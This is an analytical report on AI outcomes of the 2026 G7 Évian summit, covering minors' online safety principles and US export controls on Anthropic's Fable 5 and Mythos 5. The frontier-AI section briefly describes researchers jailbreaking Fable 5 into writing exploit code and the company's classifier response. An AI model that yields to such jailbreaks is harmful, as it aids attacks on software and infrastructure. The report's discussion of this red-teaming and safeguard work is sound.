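# The G7 Évian Summit of June 2026 and Its Outcomes on Artificial Intelligence

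## The G7, its earlier work on AI, and the texts adopted at Évian

The G7 is an informal group of seven wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The group's leaders meet once a year, and in 2026 they met from 15 to 17 June at Évian-les-Bains, a French town on Lake Geneva, where they adopted nine joint texts. One, a call for a safer digital space for minors, covers the risks that AI chatbots and AI-generated images pose to children. In another, the leaders asked finance and cybersecurity officials to take up the subject of frontier AI models, the most capable general models available at a given time. They also talked with the heads of AI companies about access to American models.

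The G7's main earlier work on AI was the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary framework for developers of advanced AI that it began in 2023. Three disputes concern what the G7 did at Évian: whether voluntary principles can protect children, who should have access to the strongest models, and whether the summit continued the earlier work or narrowed it.

### How the G7 works and what its texts are worth

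The G7 grew out of the oil crisis of 1973, and its leaders held their first summit at Rambouillet, near Paris, in 1975. It has no legal existence or permanent secretariat, according to France Diplomatie, the French foreign ministry's website. Each year, one member holds the presidency, hosts the summit, organises the ministers' meetings and supplies the resources for the work. Canada held the presidency in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027. The EU attends every summit but never presides because it is a bloc rather than a single nation, according to Malay Mail (2026). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*, the presidency also sets the agenda, while ministers and envoys known as sherpas negotiate the policies before the leaders arrive.

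Each year's host has a good deal of influence over the G7. Because the group has no permanent staff to continue its work, an initiative lasts only as long as later hosts want it to, unless an outside body adopts it.

The G7 cannot pass binding international rules (Euronews, 2026). Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, calls its commitments "politically binding", meaning that a government that breaks one may be embarrassed but cannot be taken to court. Scott belongs to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which counts the commitments in each summit's texts and grades how well members keep them. Her colleague Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, put average compliance at 78% across all subjects and 92% on AI. The AI figure rests on only four commitments, one from each of four summits. One of the two that scored 100%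 would be hard to break, since it began "We will continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI".

The weight of a G7 text depends on who endorses it. All the heads of government and the EU must agree to a leaders' declaration, so any member can block a sentence it dislikes, and the text tends to go no further than the most reluctant member will accept. At Évian the leaders used three labels, "declaration", "statement" and "call", without ranking one above another. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, described all nine texts as unanimous.

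A ministers' declaration commits the ministers responsible for one field. One example is the Common Set of Principles, seven principles on minors' online safety that the digital ministers adopted in Paris on 29 May 2026. Leaders can add their own authority to such a text by welcoming it, as they did with these principles at Évian.

A chair's statement comes from the presidency alone. In the chair's summary of the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis (G7, 2025), Canada described the members as "resolute in exploring all options" to put pressure on Russia, but the leaders had agreed no joint statement on Ukraine, according to The Logic's *Trump-less G7 summit produces consensus on AI, quantum and critical minerals*. France also issued a chair's statement for a May 2026 meeting of education ministers on children's safety online. According to a note in *G7 France* (French Presidency of the G7, 2026),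 the presidency prepared the text before the ministers met, so the text is not evidence that they agreed on its wording.

### From Charlevoix to Hiroshima

AI first appeared in the leaders' texts in 2018, when the G7 adopted a Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence at the summit Canada hosted in Charlevoix. Kirton counted 24 AI commitments that year and classed 21 of them as dealing with risks. The next four summits produced only two AI commitments in total.

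Generative AI, which produces text and images on request, revived the G7's work on AI. At Hiroshima in May 2023, the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group, the Hiroshima AI Process, to discuss generative AI by the end of the year. The ministers were to cooperate with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does economic research and sets policy standards for mostly rich countries, and with the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative that France and Canada had backed.

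The main results came within months. In a statement of 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) sets out the wider framework to which these belong. It has four parts:

- an analysis of the main risks, challenges and opportunities of generative AI;
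- guiding principles for everyone involved in making or using AI;
- the code of conduct for developers;
- joint projects on tools and good practice.

The principles and the voluntary code each have eleven points. Developers should take "appropriate measures", including independent external testing, to find and reduce risks, according to the summary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *G7 countries develop code of conduct, set of principles urging AI developers*.

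The G7 and the OECD launched the Reporting Framework in February 2025 to let outsiders see who follows the code and how. Developers fill in a questionnaire about their own practices, and their answers are public. Readers can compare firms' answers, but they are relying on each company's description of itself.

### The Kananaskis statement of 2025

Four months later, the emphasis shifted to getting governments and businesses to use AI. This is the main subject of the G7 (2025) statement on "AI for Prosperity", which the leaders adopted at Kananaskis on 17 June 2025.

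For the public sector, Canada launched a "GovAI Grand Challenge" with a series of "Rapid Solution Labs" to overcome obstacles to governments' adoption of AI. The leaders also set up a G7 AI Network to run the challenge, plan how to scale successful projects and compile a catalogue of open-source tools that members can share. For small and medium-sized firms, they launched an AI Adoption Roadmap, which fills the annex. In it they promised continued investment in adoption programmes, including access to computing power, along with exchanges of skilled workers and a "blueprint" of policy options and case studies that the OECD would help to write. On energy, the leaders acknowledged that AI would put growing pressure on electricity grids and gave their ministers until the end of 2025 to deliver a work plan. Finally, they offered to help developing countries, which had complained of being shut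 out of the technology, close gaps in infrastructure and skills, and to share access to AI "on mutually agreed terms".

Some of this quickly led to action. Energy ministers, including the American minister, agreed on the work plan in Toronto at the end of October 2025. *From commitments to coordination* (G7 France: The Évian Summit) also credits members with substantial progress on adoption, citing a German "living lab" for small firms and a €24 million French guarantee fund.

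The leaders at Kananaskis kept the Hiroshima AI Process, which their statement and its annex name five times (once only as an abbreviation), but they changed its purpose. In 2023 the G7 leaders had asked developers of advanced systems to find and reduce risks. In 2025 they wanted to use the "outcomes" of the process to make businesses and consumers more confident about adopting AI. They also promised a toolkit for firms that deploy AI and undertook to "raise awareness" of the Reporting Framework, but added no new duty for developers. The word "risks" occurs once in the whole document, in a sentence about developing countries' fear of disruption and exclusion. By Kirton's count, only eight of the statement's 47 commitments recognised any risk, and he regards the shift from risks to rewards as deliberate.

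### Who came to Évian, and why there were nine texts

France had planned the 2026 summit for 14 to 16 June, but President Emmanuel Macron moved it by a day to avoid a clash with Donald Trump's birthday celebrations, according to Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026). Trump had left the 2025 summit in Kananaskis early. At Évian, all nine leaders (the seven heads of government and the two EU presidents) stayed for the full three days, as Kirton noted in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (2026).

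Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and the Republic of Korea joined them as partner countries. Chatham House wrote that France invited Kenya instead of South Africa after Trump threatened to stay away if South Africa came. The partners took part in at least half the sessions and could send representatives to the sherpas' preparatory meetings. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine, the leaders of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and international organisations including the OECD and the World Bank attended some of the discussions. On the last day about a dozen technology executives met the leaders.

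The Évian summit used a format that came from Canada. In 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney had asked for several short statements instead of one long communiqué, which a single dispute could have blocked. *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026) contrasts Évian's nine joint statements with the chair's summary of the year before. This overstates the change, because the 2025 summit in Kananaskis also produced joint statements, including one on AI. On diplomacy, Évian added a joint text on Ukraine, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific.

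France also used separate texts to let partners choose which ones to support. A partner's support is weaker than a member's agreement. Each text that partners backed lists them near the top, but its closing line presents the text as the outcome of discussion "between G7 members", with partners contributing "exchanges of views".

### AI in the nine texts

Six of the nine G7 (2026) texts do not mention AI: the *Leaders' call for a coordinated response to the Bundibugyo ebola outbreak*, the statement on geopolitical issues, the *Leaders' declaration on mutually beneficial international partnerships*, the declaration on critical minerals, the *Leaders' Declaration on Tackling Migrant Smuggling*, and the *Leaders' declaration on the fight against drug trafficking*. The minerals declaration comes closest. In it, the members agreed to coordinate "policy measures for technology control", a phrase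 broad enough to cover AI hardware.

The other three do mention AI. The G7's *Leaders' call on the fight against cancer* (2026) describes it as a medical tool for combining patient data held in different places, bringing research into clinics faster and detecting tumours early. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) is mainly about trade and savings imbalances, but one paragraph covers frontier models and contains the requests to finance and cybersecurity officials. The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) is the only one of the three that discusses AI through much of the text, and it does so in relation to children's safety.

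The commitments in the table are Kirton's count. The last column gives the number of times the words "artificial intelligence" occur.

| Subject of the text | Partners in support | Commitments | Mentions of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical issues | None | 22 | 0 |
| Cancer | All five | 13 | 3 |
| Ebola | Egypt, India, Kenya, Korea | 11 | 0 |
| International partnerships | Kenya, Korea | 33 | 0 |
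| Critical minerals | Australia | 35 | 0 |
| Growth | Egypt, Kenya, Korea | 21 | 3 |
| Migrant smuggling | Kenya, Korea | 8 | 0 |
| Drug trafficking | Brazil, Korea | 25 | 0 |
| Minors' digital safety | All five | 14 | 6 |

Australia backed the minerals declaration but was not one of the five guests. Of the five, Korea supported seven texts, while Brazil and India, the two most populous partners, supported three each. Neither Brazil nor India backed the growth statement, which contained the G7's requests on frontier AI. This is probably weak evidence about their views on AI, because much of the statement concerns trade and economic imbalances.

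The G7 adopted no text at Évian on AI governance as a whole, which broke with 2025 and with expectations. Before the summit, Scott had expected it to focus on improving AI safety, "strong international governance" for AI and quantum technology, and common principles for minors.

Chatham House argues that France built the agenda to avoid every subject on which the United States would not engage or would take a position that the other six could not accept. The subjects it lists are climate change, the future of the world trading system, monetary and financial stability, and "broad-based digital technology governance". As a result, it says, the leaders did not address the need for public guardrails on AI development or many countries' wish to control how American and Chinese digital products are used on their territory.

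The comment cites no document or official for this, and "avoid" is a little strong, since the growth statement has a sentence each on reforming the World Trade Organization and on a resilient financial system. But the claim fits the record on AI. In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit that France hosted in Paris. Four months later, Kirton describes Trump as "fully on board" with the Kananaskis statement, which was about adoption. The United States was willing to endorse a G7 text on AI, provided that it was not mainly about restraint. Chatham House suggests that France could have published further declarations with the other members and the partners, without using the G7's name, and did not because it put dialogue with Trump first.

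Macron went further than the texts at his closing press conference, arguing that the need to regulate AI had become clear and that the work had to be international. He described a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models, and said the participants had agreed to keep working on it. None of the nine texts mentions such a platform, so his description is a chair's statement, which the United States did not formally endorse at Évian.

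## Protecting minors online: what was agreed and whether voluntary action is enough

Children's safety is the only area of AI policy on which the leaders adopted a detailed joint text at Évian. They built it on the Common Set of Principles, which the digital ministers had agreed on 29 May after months of negotiation, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). In both texts, governments mainly ask companies to act, and neither text is legally binding.

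### The ministers' seven principles

The G7 ministers introduce their seven principles with a broad list of risks, including compulsive use, harassment, grooming and sexual exploitation. They add that chatbots and other generative AI can "replicate or exacerbate existing risks".

1. Age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying a user's age, is "key". Services should use it to keep minors away from products that are illegal for them, such as pornography, alcohol and tobacco, and where a service poses other risks. They should choose the least invasive means and allow for parental consent "when needed".
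2. Safety by design means building protections into a service and switching them on by default. The defaults should help to stop others from locating or contacting a child without consent, and should curb features that lead to compulsive use. Recommendation systems, which choose what a user sees next, should favour age-appropriate content and "should not maximize minors' attention and engagement online".
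3. The creation and distribution of child sexual abuse material, and crimes involving non-consensual intimate images, "must be prevented". The ministers include AI-generated images but do not specify who must do the preventing. They encourage companies to endorse, at a minimum, a set of voluntary principles from 2020.
4. Parents should have control tools that are easy to use, respect privacy and work across services where this is technically feasible. The tools should help them manage screen time, content and account settings.
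5. Minors should learn how digital systems work and how to recognise risks. Companies should help by writing terms that a child can understand, explaining how they use personal data and making it easy to report harm. Users should also be able to tell when content is synthetic.
6. Companies should assess the risks to minors and reduce them, for example with rapid alerts about criminal activity and reporting tools designed for children. They should be open about their safeguards throughout design and development.
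7. Companies should cooperate with parents, health professionals, researchers and public authorities. The ministers want more data sharing and impartial assessment of risks, but they do not specify which data companies should share or on what terms.

The word "must" appears only once, in the third principle. Almost everything else uses "should". At the end, the ministers "call on" companies to turn the principles into action and to help work out practical ways to do so.

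The principles also leave each government considerable discretion. The first applies "consistent with applicable laws", while the third and sixth apply consistent with members' "current applicable legal obligations". The word "current" lets a government endorse the principles without promising any new law. A closing clause allows each jurisdiction its own approach.

### The leaders' call

The G7 leaders define minors as people under 18 and repeat the ministers' main ideas: safe defaults, parental controls, risk management and age assurance. They go further on some subjects.

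The leaders acknowledge that conversational AI, which includes chatbots and AI companions, can undermine children's well-being. They write that "it is important for providers" to add default safety settings, parental controls and age assurance "in a timely manner". AFP's *Campaigners urge G7 chiefs to protect children from AI risks* (2026) cites a survey in the medical journal JAMA that found more than 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used generative AI for mental health advice.

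Content provenance is information about where an image or text came from and whether AI made it. The leaders "support ongoing efforts by the industry" to make the technical tools for provenance more reliable, but they do not ask companies to label everything that AI generates.

The leaders use their firmest language on sexual deepfakes and abuse material. They say companies "must implement effective detection and removal measures" and call the ban on such content a "non-negotiable principle" in developing and deploying AI. But they commit to prohibiting it only "in accordance with national circumstances and legal frameworks".

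The leaders added a passage on extremism, writing that companies "should adopt appropriate safeguards" and work with police to reduce the recruitment of children into violent extremism and organised crime, including drug trafficking. The ministers had listed recruitment by organised criminal groups as a risk but proposed no specific response.

| Subject | Ministers, 29 May | Leaders, 17 June |
|---|---|---|
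| Age assurance | Services "should" use the least invasive means | "Call on" companies to use it while preserving privacy |
| Recommendation systems | "Should" favour suitable content and not maximise attention | "Should" favour suitable content |
| Chatbots | Named as a risk, with no separate measures | "Important" to add safe defaults, parental controls and age assurance |
| Synthetic content | Users should be able to identify it | "Support" for the industry's efforts |
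| Sexual abuse material | "Must be prevented" | Companies "must" detect and remove it |
| Extremist recruitment | No specific measure | Companies "should" adopt safeguards |
| Freedom of expression | A reason for care in checking ages | Not mentioned |

The leaders copied most of the ministers' sentence on recommendation systems but left out the next one, on maximising attention. They still welcomed the principles as a whole and voiced concern about features that maximise attention, so they did not reject that sentence. They may have been shortening the text, since they also dropped the ministers' references to screen time and geolocation.

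Still, the missing sentence is the one that conflicts most directly with how many online services make money. In *Gen Z and Gen AI*, Warren (2026) contrasts that sentence with AI companies' goal of capturing and holding attention. She adds that adolescents are especially vulnerable because the part of the brain associated with self-control is still developing, while the part that responds to peers' attention is highly sensitive.

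### A chatbot with a 14-year-old user

Suppose a company offers a general chatbot to anyone with an email address. A 14-year-old signs up with a false date of birth and talks to it for hours each night about feeling lonely.

Under the ministers' principles, the company should not rely on the date of birth if the risks warrant a better check. Once it has reason to think the user is a minor, it should apply protective settings, offer parental controls, curb features that encourage compulsive use and give the child an easy way to report harm. It should also have assessed these risks beforehand. The sentence on maximising attention may not apply, because it covers recommendation systems and a chatbot that only answers messages may not have one.

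The leaders' call fits the case more closely because it names conversational AI and lists default safety settings, parental controls and age assurance as measures for the company to provide. If the chatbot also produces images, the company must detect and remove any sexual images of minors.

Companies can already do much of this voluntarily. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* describes how ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies stronger protections when the estimate is uncertain. The protections cover subjects including self-harm, body image and secrecy. ChatGPT also encourages young users to seek help offline from people they trust.

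A company that does nothing faces no penalty from the G7. Neither text sets a deadline for companies, appoints a regulator or provides for a public list of who has complied. Any consequence has to come from national law, so it depends on where the child lives. The texts also do not settle whether a 14-year-old should be using an AI companion, whether a parent must agree, or how accurate the age check has to be, so two companies could answer these questions in opposite ways and both claim to follow the principles.

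### Is a voluntary baseline worth having?

The governments' case rests on what the G7 could realistically achieve. The G7 cannot legislate, but many of the largest online services are American, so a common position that includes the United States has some value. The UK government's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online* presents the principles as the first common G7 approach and as setting "clear expectations" that companies will build in safety from the start. The EU is also a party to both texts, so the European Commission, which enforces EU rules on the largest platforms, can cite them to any company that dismisses child protection as a purely European concern.

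American support was uncertain. Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* reports that American reservations weakened the passage on data centres at the same meeting in Paris. Leanda Barrington-Leach, who heads the children's rights group 5Rights, told AFP that no other subject could persuade the United States to endorse a text calling for oversight and rules. Her comment is a strong point in the governments' favour because she is a critic of the technology companies.

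UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, also saw the agreement as a breakthrough, but only a first step. In *First-ever G7 principles to protect children online* (UNICEF, 2026), deputy executive director Kitty van der Heijden asked governments to quickly turn the principles into "concrete obligations for the companies", because "we were too slow with social media". The charity World Vision took a similar view in *G7 Principles Mark Step Forward for Children's Safety Online* (Harvey, 2026), which called implementation "the real test" and asked for enforceable action backed by regulation. The statement cites a 26,385% rise in AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in a year but gives no totals. A percentage that large usually means a small starting number, though it still indicates rapid growth.

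OpenAI wants an international youth safety institute, either a new body or a national AI institute with a global mandate. Evidence about children and chatbots will take years to gather, so OpenAI argues for a permanent body to share research and keep guidance up to date. It also wants common standards for independent audits, so that audits can work across jurisdictions.

OpenAI goes further than the G7 on some points. It supports annual risk assessments, a ban on privacy-invasive targeted advertising to young people, and laws with "oversight and enforcement measures". These positions don't fit easily with AFP's description of American technology giants as hostile to any regulation. OpenAI has its own interests here, since it already has parental controls and age prediction, and rules requiring them would cost it less than they would cost a rival starting from nothing. Its foundation also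 supports the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, which it says the new body could build on.

In 5Rights Foundation's *Test for G7 leaders will be holding tech firms accountable*, Barrington-Leach calls for regulators to act earlier, so that products children are likely to use are "certified safe before they reach the market". She argues that harm comes from the way companies design their products, so digital literacy, parental controls and content removal come too late and leave families to deal with the problem. She objected to the leaders' lunch with technology executives because companies that profit from children's attention have little incentive to fix the design themselves.

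Certification would make the principles enforceable, but it needs agreed tests. Testing whether a chatbot encourages emotional dependence is much harder than testing a toy for lead paint, and the leaders' support for "common standards" in assessing AI models suggests that governments do not yet have such standards. The proposal would also cover almost every general chatbot, and perhaps every major update. Starting with AI companions and products marketed to children would be more practical. Clara Chappaz, France's AI ambassador, has suggested a milder version, in which governments get companies to evaluate their models before children use them.

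Chatham House calls the action that the leaders asked of industry "essentially voluntary", and the example of the 14-year-old supports this. The main exception is illegal sexual content, where the obligation comes from criminal law rather than from the G7.

The members' own conduct is the best evidence on whether voluntary action is enough. By the time of the summit, Canada and Britain were banning social media for under-16s, AFP reported, and France was expected to follow with its own restriction. Warren attributes such bans to the failure of voluntary safeguards. Several governments that endorsed the principles evidently did not think voluntary action was enough for social media, and it is hard to see why it would work better for chatbots.

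### What the texts add to existing law

The texts add little to existing EU rules on social media. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, already requires platforms open to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for their privacy, safety and security. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks they pose to minors. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The ministers' principles on safety by design and risk management set out much the same expectations, but with no fine for companies that fail to meet them.

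Private conversations with chatbots fit poorly within the Act's definition of an online platform, which is a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public. The EU's AI Act does prohibit systems that exploit a person's age in ways that cause significant harm, but this is narrower than a general duty to protect minors. Outside Europe, AFP found few rules on children's access to AI beyond initiatives such as California's restrictions on chatbots, which followed several teenage suicides. The leaders' paragraph on conversational AI therefore adds the most, because it covers the area with the least existing law, but it sets only a shared expectation.

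The principles did not help France legislate either. In July 2026 the European Commission issued a "detailed opinion" on a bill by the French deputy Laure Miller, according to FW.MEDIA's *Protection des mineurs* (2026). The Commission uses such opinions to warn that a national draft may conflict with EU law. Later that month the EU took a tougher line on platforms but spared parents, according to Euronews' *Sécurité des enfants en ligne* (2026). By September the French scheme had failed legal review and Macron was seeking an EU-wide social media ban for under-15s, according to FW.MEDIA's *Mineurs et réseaux sociaux* (2026).

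### Can age assurance respect privacy and free expression?

Almost every other protection depends on knowing which users are children. Jiji Press' *G7 Adopts Common Principles to Protect Minors over Internet Use* (2026) names age verification and AI-made sexual images as the two points the Paris meeting emphasised. The ministers want age assurance to be robust, reliable, risk-based, appropriate, rights-respecting, privacy-preserving and interoperable. These qualities can conflict, and the ministers do not rank them.

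Identity documents establish age reliably, but a company that collects them can link a name to everything a person reads or asks. Someone who needs anonymity, such as a teenager with questions about sexuality or an adult writing about an abusive employer, may stay away. A separate service could check the document and tell the company only whether the person is old enough. This protects privacy well if the service does not record where it sends the answer, but it still excludes people without documents.

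Estimating age from a face or from behaviour avoids asking users for an identity document, but the estimates are sometimes wrong. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are minors, and its estimates are right 90% of the time for minors and adults alike. It will identify 90 minors and miss 10. It will also treat 90 of the 900 adults as children, so half of the accounts it restricts will belong to adults. Those adults can accept a limited service or prove their age, which means showing an identity document after all.

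The ministers want to match the age check to the risk. This works reasonably well at the extremes. A pornography site can justify a strict check, while a homework tool can give everyone the protective settings without asking their age. It works less well for a general chatbot, which the same person may use both for homework and as a confidant. The Digital Services Act is also more cautious than the G7 here, since Article 28 does not oblige platforms to process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. Privacy regulators regard the question as unresolved. *G7 privacy chiefs push safer digital spaces for children* (Khan, 2026) reports that the G7's data protection authorities devoted their annual meeting in June to children's privacy online.

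### The October meeting and the proposed scientific platform

The leaders asked their ministers to meet regularly and assess progress by the end of 2026. The ministers met online on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reported on the meeting from the record that Japan's communications ministry published the next day. The five partner countries joined the discussion of minors but not the other item, on the security of AI.

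France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the online risks to young people. In the Paris declaration of the G7 (2026), ministers had noted that France would "initiate discussions on building a scientific initiative". Five months later the initiative had a name, but the members still had to discuss how to launch it. The platform could help produce the tests that certification would need, but it could not audit companies unless governments gave it that power.

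The chair's statement from the meeting covers only AI security, so the discussion of minors produced no equivalent text. According to 春夏冬, Japan's minister spoke mainly about digital literacy for all generations and cooperation with the other members, and announced no new duties for companies.

The ministers do not appear to have published an assessment of progress by early December, and it is somewhat unclear how they would measure it. In June UNICEF called on the G7 to publish "the agreed implementation plan", but its statement links only to the principles, and neither the principles nor the leaders' call mentions a plan. If one exists, it does not seem to be public.

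France pursued both rules and voluntary promises at home. In November, Macron told the newspaper Les Échos that any use of AI that puts children at risk should be banned (Loupia, 2026, *Chatbots, jouets connectés*). The article appeared on the day that OpenAI and Anthropic were due to commit to a charter at the Paris Peace Forum. The scientific platform has less time, because France's presidency ends in December and the United States will then decide whether the G7 continues to work on it.

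## Frontier AI: access to American models and the tasks given to officials

On 12 June 2026, three days before the summit opened, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. The order overshadowed the leaders' discussion of AI at Évian and turned a general worry about dependence on American technology into a specific complaint.

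### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 has strong ones and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations use it to find weaknesses in software before attackers do.

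The government used export controls, which normally restrict sending goods or technology abroad. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

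The administration cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards against malicious use (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

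Anthropic replied that the finding was trivial because every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It argued that government recalls over jailbreaks this narrow would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. It also objected to the procedure. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants a law to set out a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". The test results are the company's own, and it had a strong interest in the outcome, but it says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that its safeguards were very strong.

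On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, in a letter that did not mention Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised US officials earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for government research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

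### The executives' lunch

Both models were still offline on 17 June, when the leaders held a working lunch with AI executives. The Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026) that the theme was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. France also invited smaller companies from the six G7 countries other than the United States (Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI, Synthesia and Cohere) and Sarvam AI from India. Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, The National reported.

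Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts the lunch as the second formal session between G7 leaders and companies. The first was in 2011, when President Nicolas Sarkozy invited internet executives to the summit at Deauville. Business federations lobby the G7 through a group called the Business 7, but their recommendations cover many subjects, while the Évian session dealt only with AI. Kirton notes that none of the leaders is an expert on AI.

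Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials now recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but described their response as "strictly nationalist". He said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best models to itself, and warned that American AI companies might lose value if access to their products could disappear overnight. He wanted cooperation to start with security and cybersecurity agencies. France would meanwhile spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

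Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appealed to shared interests instead of criticizing. She said that Europeans and Americans already use each other's technology and that their financial systems are interconnected, so both sides would gain if Europeans could safely use the best models. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, also wanted the technology to be available to all countries, but added that Europe had to catch up.

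Altman asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", impartially analyse models' capabilities and risks, and give governments a place to cooperate. He said that AI companies should not decide the future of the technology alone. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, told the Associated Press that the participants had discussed a "number of proposals" on governance. "I think the consensus was we need something," he said, which suggests that they did not agree on what was needed.

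### What the leaders adopted

Very little of this reached the texts. The growth statement of the G7 has one paragraph on frontier AI, in which the leaders do the following:

- They ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in finance, and to consider its effects on productivity and jobs. Financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies should take part.
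- They ask the G7 cyber expert group, which brings together cybersecurity specialists from financial authorities, to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate".
- They encourage cybersecurity agencies and existing G7 groups to talk to each other more.

The paragraph sets no deadline and does not require anyone to report back. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* said officials would be "assessing" how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, but the leaders asked only for discussion of AI's opportunities and risks.

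Finance was still a sensible place to start. Cybersecurity experts fear that Mythos could make attacks on banks much more effective, and no European bank had access to it at the time of the summit, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The cyber expert group had also already encouraged governments to monitor AI, work with companies and universities, and deal with cybersecurity risks early, in a statement that HM Treasury (2025) published in October 2025.

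The leaders' growth statement does not mention access to AI models, but two passages touch on related issues. The first, issued five days after Washington imposed an export restriction on Anthropic, calls on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but it is about energy and other commodities. The second says the leaders want to reduce "excessive dependencies" in critical technologies and address "the risk of technology leakage". A French official could quote the phrase about dependencies to argue against relying on American AI, and an American official could quote the one about leakage to defend the June order. Neither reading would be quite fair, since the passage mainly concerns other countries' "non-market policies", a term that G7 governments usually apply to China.

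The leaders made no commitment to test frontier models or to adopt common standards for them. Such a commitment would have been the summit's most important result on AI. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, writes that the leaders unanimously agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, but those words come from their call on minors, where they concern evidence about children's safety online.

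### The trusted partners scheme

Outside the formal sessions, officials discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models that were closed to other foreigners. The Financial Times first reported the idea, and Reuters confirmed it with three unnamed diplomats. One said delegates raised it mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. Another said the partners could be countries or companies, and the third said no statement was expected.

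The scheme to give "trusted partners" access to cutting-edge US AI models appears in neither the growth statement nor the leaders' call. The White House neither confirmed nor denied it, saying only that Trump's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

Project Glasswing already worked in a similar way to the scheme, except that Anthropic chose the partners. Before the June order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some that run hospitals, power networks and water systems. The scheme would have given the US government at least part of the choice of partners.

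Macron said after the summit that he expected progress within weeks, and Bitter cited reports in July that the United States would lead a coalition of trusted partners. No government appears to have announced such a coalition by early December. The most likely explanation is that the scheme lost its urgency on 1 July, when Washington lifted the ban and allies no longer needed an exemption.

### Can allies rely on American models?

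Washington had a reasonable security case, even if the Amazon report was as harmless as Anthropic claims. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, so only its safeguards prevent the public from using those abilities. Anthropic also concedes that it probably cannot make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects someone to eventually find a "universal" one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Waiting for proof of the danger could allow an attack on a power grid, while an unnecessary suspension would mean a few weeks of lost business. Uljan Sharka, who heads Domyn and has no obvious reason to defend Trump, said the administration had been "pushed and forced to take action" by the way Anthropic promoted its models.

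This is a good argument for caution but a weaker one for a ban based on nationality. Under the order as written, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital in Lyon could not. And if a Chinese model could write the same exploit, the ban did not deny foreigners that particular ability.

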